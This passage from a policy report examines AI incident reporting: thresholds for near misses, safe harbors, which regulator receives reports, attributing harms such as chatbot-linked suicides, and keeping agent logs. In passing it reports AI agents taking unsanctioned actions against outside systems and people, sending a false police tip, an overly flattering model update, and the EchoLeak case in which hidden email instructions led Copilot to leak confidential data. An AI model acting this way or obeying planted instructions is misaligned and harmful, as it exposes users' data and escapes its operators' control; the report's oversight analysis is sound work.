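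| Make it easier to identify which agent took an action | Police received a tip without knowing its source |
| Specify what data developers must preserve | Investigators cannot reconstruct what an agent did from logs that no longer exist |
| Try out safe harbors, which protect those who report early and candidly | A frank report can be used against the company that wrote it |
| Require plans to fix failures, check that developers carry them out, and share the lessons | The EU does not require developers to share lessons routinely |

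Independent investigation and preserved data would probably add the most to what governments learn. A developer that investigates itself chooses which questions to answer, and after data breaches many companies have avoided creating a written report. The White House's nonbinding accord with leading developers may provide some outside scrutiny. The companies agreed on December 3 to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). But an auditor hired by the developer is less independent than an investigator appointed by a government, particularly if the developer can choose a more lenient auditor next time.

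More precise rules on evidence are not imminent. In November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) listed evidence collection, information sharing, and the division of responsibilities between developers and users as areas for future work.

### How many near misses to report

Near misses are much more common than disasters, so an authority can learn from them sooner. Hoefer argues that many reports together can show which controls fail repeatedly and which alarming behaviors rarely lead to harm. California has only a handful of frontier developers and requires a report only after death or injury, so it may go years without enough reports to show any pattern.

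The opposite risk is that governments receive too many reports. Schwab and colleagues note that in ten evaluation runs, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, recorded 19 events in which agents took unsanctioned actions against real systems or people. At that rate, a developer that carried out 500 similar runs a year would have 950 events to report. Reading the reports would take about one full-time official at two hours per report, and investigating the events would take the developer about 20 full-time employees at 40 hours per event. Tests designed to probe dangerous abilities probably produce such events more often than ordinary use does, but ordinary use is far more extensive.

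Employing 20 people is a modest expense for a company with billions in revenue, but it could be a burden for smaller developers. A rule that treats every event alike would also divert experienced staff from the few that matter. A tiered rule would avoid much of this by having developers report serious incidents within days and minor ones in a monthly summary, much as NHTSA lets robotaxi companies report minor crashes the following month. The summary would need a common scale of severity, which the federal practices leave for future work.

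NHTSA's decision not to require reports of near misses is a weak precedent for AI. Near misses on the road are hard to define and easy to overlook, but an AI agent's contact with an outside system usually leaves a digital record. If developers keep their logs, the case for requiring reports of near misses is stronger for AI agents than for cars.

A broader duty would also make AI look more dangerous. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases drawn largely from news reports, recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025. The 55 percent increase reflects wider use of AI, more attention from journalists and any change in the harm from each use. Mandatory reports of near misses would also raise the count, so a government should expect an increase in the first year and not treat it as evidence that safety has worsened.

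### Secrecy, evidence and safe harbors

A useful report explains what failed, when the developer found out and which safeguards fell short. Hoefer points out that the same details would help a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor establish what the company knew. Detailed reports may also reveal trade secrets or show attackers how to exploit a weakness that other developers have not yet fixed. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) emphasizes getting "actionable information to the right sets of actors". The forum represents the developers that would have to report, so it has an interest in limiting who sees the information, but the concern about attackers is reasonable.

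In Laube and Böhme's audit model, a company weighs the cost of reporting an incident against the risk of a penalty for not reporting it. The model can illustrate what a safe harbor might change, with the chance that others discover the incident replacing the chance of an audit. Suppose an agent enters another company's system, a law covers the incident, and reporting it would cost the developer $3 million in legal exposure, staff time and bad publicity.

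| Rule | Cost of reporting | Penalty for silence | Developer reports if the chance of discovery is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand with no penalty | $3 million | None | 100% |
| Fine of $1 million | $3 million | $1 million | 75% |
| Fine of $1 million and a safe harbor | $0.5 million | $1 million | 33% |
| Fine of $9 million | $3 million | $9 million | 25% |

In this example, a safe harbor increases reporting almost as much as a ninefold increase in the fine. The safe harbor would matter most for events that outsiders are unlikely to notice. Hugging Face detected the attack on its own systems, so OpenAI was unlikely to be able to keep it secret, but an incomplete visa application might never have been noticed.

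But a safe harbor also reduces what an incident costs the developer, which weakens its reason to prevent incidents. If the safe harbor only protects against regulators' penalties for promptly reported incidents, victims could still sue, so it may not change whether a developer that fears lawsuits most decides to report. A compromise similar to what Schwarcz and colleagues propose for data breaches would bar victims from using the report as evidence but let them obtain the underlying logs.

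*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes liability safe harbors for reporting systems set up by regulation. For a framework that developers commit to join, it suggests a kind of bond, which developers would pay in advance and get back in stages if they took part in good faith. A developer that concealed an incident would risk losing the deposit if the concealment were discovered, and the government would not have to win a case in court.

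The aviation record is somewhat encouraging. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91 percent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft are reported to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Airlines have little to lose by reporting these collisions because they are seldom to blame, and at least ten other sources supplement the main reporting system. The FAA also runs at least eight voluntary reporting programs for groups such as pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers. AI developers will be less willing to report failures of their own safeguards, but the aviation record supports collecting reports from employees, customers and affected organizations as well as from developers.

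Wei and Heim suggest separate systems for learning and for accountability. A government could let developers report minor incidents confidentially to a body that cannot punish them, and require them to report serious incidents to a regulator with the power to do so. The distinction between minor and serious would have to depend on facts that an auditor can check, such as whether the agent reached an outside system. Otherwise developers could describe serious incidents as minor, just as employers in New York can decide that their hiring software falls outside the law.

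### Whether a regulator is the right recipient

The duty to notify a regulator has the best evidence behind it of any provision in breach notification laws. Publishing the notices as well made no clear difference, so California may lose little deterrence by keeping AI incident reports confidential. However, the water utilities improved after they had to give their reports to the public, which suggests that confidentiality could weaken deterrence.

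Confidential reports also do less to help other developers. A regulator can warn those developers without publishing the whole report, but it needs the staff and expertise to recognize a general problem. Breach regulators receive notices from many operators about similar failures. AI authorities will have to analyze each report more closely because they will receive fewer reports, about less familiar failures.

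The agencies that receive reports have different powers. California's Office of Emergency Services coordinates disaster response and does not supervise AI companies, although the state's attorney general can seek fines. The EU's AI Office can demand documents, as it did from OpenAI and Anthropic. Breach regulators may have reduced identity theft by investigating companies, and the EU's arrangement is closer to that approach than California's is.

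The US federal recipient of incident reports may lack independence. The Commerce Department's center for AI standards, one of the agencies behind the voluntary practices, also tests models before release. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reports that officials there were asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the center's independence. A developer might hesitate to send the center a candid report if it expected political appointees to use the report against it or to treat a rival more leniently.

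### What voluntary disclosures can show

Developers shared some information before these laws existed. By 2025 companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, although the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting* (2025) found it unclear how they used the agreement. New duties and pressure from Washington therefore cannot account for all the disclosures of 2026. Anthropic told the State Department about the visa applications the day before news of the White House demand broke, so the demand cannot have prompted that notice.

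Companies had other reasons to come forward. Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the attack on its systems before OpenAI accepted responsibility. Anthropic had recently signed the White House accord and filed for a public share offering later in October, and a company about to sell shares has reason to disclose problems before investors find them. A duty to report might have produced the same disclosures, earlier ones, or more carefully worded ones.

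Several voluntary disclosures do not prove that companies disclose most incidents. If developers disclosed ten of 40 incidents in a year, every known case could be a voluntary disclosure while the other 30 remained hidden. Victims, journalists and government testers uncovered some incidents, which is a reason to suspect that others remain unknown, but these cases are not enough to estimate how many.

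The Hugging Face case allows a limited comparison of two laws. California's reporting trigger excluded the incident, and no mandatory report followed. The EU's trigger was broad enough that it may have covered the incident, and the AI Office received a notification and then used its powers to request more information. This is consistent with the idea that a broader trigger and larger fines bring in more information. But this is a single event, OpenAI may have chosen to notify the EU regardless, and receiving information is only the first step toward preventing another incident.

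The state laws that start in January 2027 will not provide the kind of evidence that breach laws did. New York and Illinois define an incident essentially as California does, and the same few developers sell their models in every state. A company will probably follow the strictest deadline everywhere, which leaves no comparison group. Changes in how many reports a developer files will also be hard to interpret, since the developer may release several new models in a year.

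Governments could learn more by recording when each incident happened, when the developer detected it, when the developer notified someone, and who found it first. If a new duty led developers to monitor their agents better, the time to detection should fall, along with the share of incidents that outsiders find first. If the duty only made developers report faster, the time from detection to notification would fall but the time to detection would stay the same. To find out whether reports prevent harm elsewhere, an authority would have to warn other developers about a failure and check whether it becomes less common among them, which would require those developers to keep looking for it.

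## Harms that cannot be traced to a model with confidence

An AI agent that breaks into a computer system usually leaves a digital record of what it did. It is much harder to show that a chatbot contributed to a suicide or that hiring software kept someone from getting a job. If a law requires notice only after proof that a particular system caused or helped to cause a particular harm, many victims will never be notified. Breach and credit laws avoid this problem because they require notice after an event that the operator can observe. Drug regulators look for suspicious patterns across many reports, since a single report can't prove that a drug caused the harm.

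### Four obstacles to attribution

**Several causes act together.** A lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT coached Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, to kill himself. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company told the court that the chatbot had directed Raine more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had told it about suicidal thoughts going back several years before he first used it.

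Those facts would not settle the question even if nobody disputed them. A chatbot can recommend help many times and still do harm in other messages. Someone who already has suicidal thoughts may be especially vulnerable to that harm.

The case is still at an early stage. In February, the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) grouped it with similar suits under one judge, Ethan Schulman. In August he approved a team of lawyers to lead for the plaintiffs, as MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports. By December 1 there were 33 coordinated suits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), and the two sides disagreed about whether ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI says it is a service, which would shield the company from the stricter standards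 of product liability law. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco*, published the same day, describes the families as still learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

One of the newer suits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026. His family's lawyers, Tech Justice Law (2026), say that he had no history of mental health problems and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause. If so, OpenAI cannot point to the kind of risk factors it cites in the Raine case. But the lack of another known cause does not prove that ChatGPT caused his death.

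**The harm appears only across a population.** Mengesha and colleagues estimated that chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 2.4 million conversations with US users seeking support about them in 2024, and in 4 million in 2025. The AI Incident Database contained two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025.

A single bad reply does not show that anyone came to harm, and a user cannot tell whether other people get better ones. The trend is visible only in the totals. Conversations in which users sought such support rose from about 4 million to 12 million. The number of bad replies also grew, but more slowly, so the share of conversations with a bad reply fell from about 60 to 33 percent. These figures are rough because they apply OpenAI's published data on ChatGPT to all chatbots. Allowing for uncertainty, Mengesha and colleagues estimate a 59 percent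 chance that the risk per conversation fell while use grew. They consider this kind of harm too private and diffuse for individual reports, and recommend surveys and data from the companies instead.

**The person does not know that AI was involved.** The Philadelphia police had a false tip from July to October 2026 before Anthropic told them its model had sent it. Job applicants may never find out that software scored them. AI Law Wiki lists a class action from January 2026, *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, in which the plaintiffs argue that the output of AI hiring tools counts as a consumer report under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. If the courts agree, an employer that plans to reject someone because of such a report would have to give them a copy first, as it must with an ordinary background check.

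**The records are missing.** *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) discusses EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's office assistant, Copilot. Researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data without any action by the user. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but the public advisories leave out the details that would explain it. Copilot may have mistaken the hidden instructions for the user's own, or it may have identified them as an outsider's and followed them anyway. Without the logs, people outside Microsoft cannot tell which happened or whether the fix was adequate.

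Better records could answer the question about Copilot, but they could not show what would have happened to Raine without ChatGPT. Legislatures therefore also have to decide whether requiring a notice should depend on what caused the harm.

### Exposure, decision and causation triggers

A California retailer must notify customers when an outsider obtains their readable personal data, whether or not anyone misuses it. If the retailer first had to link the breach to an identity theft, it would send few notices, because investigators can trace few such thefts to a particular breach. A lender must also explain a refusal even if the refusal was correct and the applicant soon got a better loan elsewhere. Breaches and refusals tend to leave traces in the operator's own records, so an auditor can check whether a notice was due. A low-risk exemption makes the duty depend on harm again, but the operator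 only has to predict whether harm is likely, not prove what caused it.

| Trigger | Example | What must be true | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | California's breach law | An outsider obtained readable data | Harm that involves no such exposure |
| Decision | US credit denial notice | The lender refused credit or worsened its terms | Harm without a formal decision, such as bad advice |
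| Potential harm | EU cybersecurity directive (NIS2) | The incident caused severe disruption or could have | Events whose danger the operator underestimates |
| Causation | EU AI Act | The AI system caused serious harm or probably did | Harm with several possible causes |

The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that "directly or indirectly leads to" death, serious damage or certain other harms. For high-risk systems, the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) counts an AI system's failure as a cause if the harm would not, or probably would not, have occurred in the same form without it. The guidance does not cover general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT, although the same definition applies to them. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still describes the guidance as a draft. The same page gives the postponed starting dates for the duty to report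 serious incidents, including August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Under the draft, "indirectly" has a broad meaning. A provider (the company that supplies the system) would have to report a case in which software misread a medical scan and a patient was harmed because a doctor relied on the result. Credit scoring software that wrongly flags someone as unreliable can also be an indirect cause if a lender then refuses the loan. But harm that results from a user's unexpected error does not count, which gives the provider in the medical case a reason to blame the doctor.

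The draft also limits reports about fundamental rights to significant violations on a large scale. If hiring software rejected one woman because of her sex, her case would therefore not qualify unless it were part of a pattern among many applicants, which she usually cannot see.

Even a broad definition of causation can exclude most of the harm a system does. Suppose software overlooks tumors in 100 scans, and the doctors who rely on it miss 60 of them. Without the software, they would still have missed 40 of those 60. The software therefore caused 20 missed diagnoses, but the chance that it caused any particular one of the 60 is only one in three.

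The draft mentions two standards of proof in one sentence, "reasonably likely" and "more probable". A one-in-three chance that the software caused a given case might meet the "reasonably likely" standard. Under the "more probable" standard, the provider would not have to report any of the 60 cases, although its software caused 20 of them.

A causation trigger also requires a company to put in writing what it may later deny in court. OpenAI could hardly tell a regulator that ChatGPT had probably contributed to a death while telling a judge that it had not. With an exposure trigger, the company would only have to state facts such as the date, the model version and what the chatbot wrote.

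With chatbots, it is hard to decide what counts as exposure. According to OpenAI figures that Mengesha and colleagues cite, about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had roughly 850 million weekly users in December 2025, so a notice after every such conversation would go to about 1.3 million people a week, many of whom would have received a good reply.

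A narrower trigger could be a reply that breaks the developer's own safety rules, or the use of a model version with a known fault. Ezell and colleagues mention an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o model excessively flattering. OpenAI presumably knew who had used the updated model, even if it could not tell whether the flattery had harmed any of them. It described the fault publicly, which served as a general notice, though no law required one.

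### Finding suspects in unproven reports

Doctors, patients and drug companies report suspected side effects without having to prove that a drug caused them. Regulators then look for drugs whose reports mention a particular problem unusually often. One common measure is the reporting odds ratio, which an AI authority could calculate in the same way.

Suppose an authority has 1,000 reports about chatbot A, 30 of which mention dangerous medical advice. It also has 10,000 reports about all other chatbots, 100 of which mention the same problem.

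| | Mention dangerous medical advice | Mention something else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |
| All other chatbots | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

reporting odds ratio = (30 ÷ 970) ÷ (100 ÷ 9,900) ≈ 3.1

The odds that a report mentions dangerous medical advice are therefore about three times as high for A as for the others. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 2.0 to 4.6, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. But A is not necessarily three times as dangerous, because the ratio only compares reports with other reports. A high ratio is a reason to read the individual reports, request the developer's logs and test the chatbot.

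The ratio can also change when the chatbot does not. The table shows what could happen if A stayed as safe as before and reports about other chatbots did not change.

| Event | Reports on A that mention the advice | Other reports on A | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 30 | 970 | 3.1 |
| A news story prompts 40 more reports of bad advice | 70 | 970 | 7.1 |
| A billing fault prompts 2,000 complaints | 30 | 2,970 | 1.0 |
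| Use of A doubles, and so do all reports about it | 60 | 1,940 | 3.1 |

Publicity can more than double the ratio, while many unrelated complaints can hide the problem completely. Unlike a simple count, the ratio stays the same if use of A grows evenly, but it can still mislead if people start to use A more heavily for one purpose.

Suppose A is popular for health questions and had 3 million medical conversations, while all the other chatbots together had 5 million. Its 30 reports are then 10 per million medical conversations, and the others' 100 reports are 20 per million. By this measure A is half as dangerous as the others, although its reporting odds ratio is 3.1. Even this comparison assumes that users report the same share of bad advice for each chatbot.

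To turn incident counts into rates, an authority needs exposure data, such as the number of conversations on each subject, and usually only the developer has them. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, could divide self-driving car incidents by miles driven because California collects the mileage of test vehicles. They had no such figure for deepfakes, so they used the popularity of eight software projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, which may reflect programmers' interest more than how often criminals use the software. They also tried to correct for media attention and late reports, but concluded that statistical models alone could not determine the level of risk. They recommend that experts judge it with the help of the data.

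The method can help when a harm has several causes or appears only across a population, but not when people do not know that AI was involved, because they will not name the system in a report. It will also miss a fault that all chatbots share, since no single chatbot would stand out.

### Records for reconstructing what an agent did

Once a pattern looks suspicious, investigators need to know what happened in individual cases. Ezell and colleagues identify three groups of records that investigators would need for an AI agent, for example if an agent that manages a lawyer's email sent a confidential file to a stranger.

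**Activity logs** contain the inputs and outputs of the model and the software around it, including the developer's standing instructions, the lawyer's request, the emails the agent read, its written reasoning, and each action it took and when. They might show that the agent read an email with hidden instructions just before it sent the file.

System records list the model version, its settings and any recent changes. They might show that an update the previous week had weakened the filter for suspicious emails.

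Tool records list the other programs the agent used, what each one returned, and any errors. They might show that the lawyer had given the agent access to every client's files when it needed only one client's. Some of this information may be on the user's computer, so the developer would have to ask for it.

With these records, investigators may be able to reproduce the incident. They could run the same agent 100 times with the hidden instructions and 100 times without them. If it sends the file in 40 of the first 100 runs and in none of the others, the instructions almost certainly caused the leak. Investigators rarely get such direct evidence about a human decision. But they need access to the same model version, which the developer may have retired, and they cannot use this method to test whether a person who used a chatbot would have come to harm without it.

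Logs also have limits as evidence. Ezell and colleagues warn that an agent's written reasoning does not always match the process that produced its actions. A log can leave out earlier events too. Screenshots of an agent's browser, for example, may not show whether the user or the agent accepted a website's terms in a previous session.

Many logs may no longer exist when someone asks for them. In 2025, Ezell and colleagues reported that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered some customers agreements under which they stored nothing unless the law required it. In the data that Abraham and colleagues used, reports of self-driving car incidents appeared an average of 170 days after the event. With a similar delay, a log kept for 30 days would have been deleted more than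 four months before the report appeared.

Keeping all logs for years would preserve evidence but create a large store of private conversations that hackers could steal. Ezell and colleagues instead suggest a default storage period that developers extend when an investigation requires it, with longer periods for riskier uses such as financial decisions. Incident reports could contain edited extracts, while investigators could ask for the complete logs.

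The Commission's draft guidance would require a provider, after an incident, to tell the authorities before it changes the system in a way that could affect a later investigation, for example by modifying log files or overwriting training data. This would not protect logs that the provider deleted before it learned of the incident.

### Whom to tell when the cause is uncertain

An operator that suspects a harm but cannot prove it could notify everyone exposed, issue a public notice, or report confidentially to an authority and notify people later if the evidence gets stronger. These options differ in how much they risk false alarms, lost privacy, distress and missed victims.

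Suppose a developer suspects that an update made its chatbot give dangerous advice about medication. While the update was in use, 100,000 people asked it about medication. The developer thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the suspicion is correct, in which case 500 of these people received dangerous advice. Assume that half of the people who are sent an individual notice read it, and that 16 percent of people see a public notice. The 16 percent figure is the share of participants in the browsing study who had read about any of six major security incidents.

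| Design | Individual notices sent if the suspicion is wrong | People with dangerous advice reached if it is right | Privacy and distress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notify everyone exposed | 100,000 | 250, immediately | Someone else may open the message; many people worry needlessly |
| Public notice | None | 80, immediately | Names nobody, but may also alarm people who never asked about medication |
| Confidential report, then individual notices after 60 days | None | 250, after 60 days | An authority may see private conversations; little needless worry |

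If the developer notifies everyone, on average only one recipient in 1,000 will have received dangerous advice. People who often get such notices could learn to ignore them, although the evidence for this fatigue is weak. But waiting can be worse. If the advice injures five people a week, about 43 will be hurt during a 60-day wait. Immediate notices might prevent about half of those injuries, if everyone who read one stopped following the advice.

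Good logs can improve on all three designs. If the developer can search its logs for the dangerous advice, it can write to the 500 people who received it and leave out the other 99,500. It only has to establish who received the advice, which is simpler than establishing whom the advice hurt. The search intrudes on privacy, though less if software does most of it and employees read only the likely matches. The developer would still miss customers whose conversations it had deleted, so it might also need a public notice.

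The best design also depends on what recipients can do. Someone who received bad advice about a drug can call a pharmacist, so an early notice is worth some false alarms. Someone who learns that a flattering chatbot may have influenced their decisions a year ago can do much less, so a confidential report may be a better first step. A specific notice, such as "On March 3 our chatbot gave you the wrong dose", is more useful and probably less distressing than "our chatbot may have harmed you".

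Conversations about suicide are the hardest case. A badly written notice could distress someone still at risk, and someone else in the household might see it. If the person has died, a notice to their account may reach nobody. The San Francisco Focal reports that the Habib family went without information for three months while Lebanese police examined their son's devices. A law could let close relatives ask a developer whether its systems had flagged a conversation before the death, but some people would not have wanted their family to know.

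The Raine case shows that a company and a family can disagree about how much to reveal. OpenAI submitted the chat transcripts to the court under seal because they were sensitive, but the family then chose to keep only part of them sealed, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025).

A confidential report also needs a deadline, or the people affected may never hear about it. Robodebt, for example, continued for years after an unpublished tribunal ruling against its method. An AI law could give the authority 60 days to decide whether people should be told, and require the developer to notify them if the authority misses that deadline. A developer would then gain nothing from a slow investigation, although an overworked authority might let some needless notices go out.
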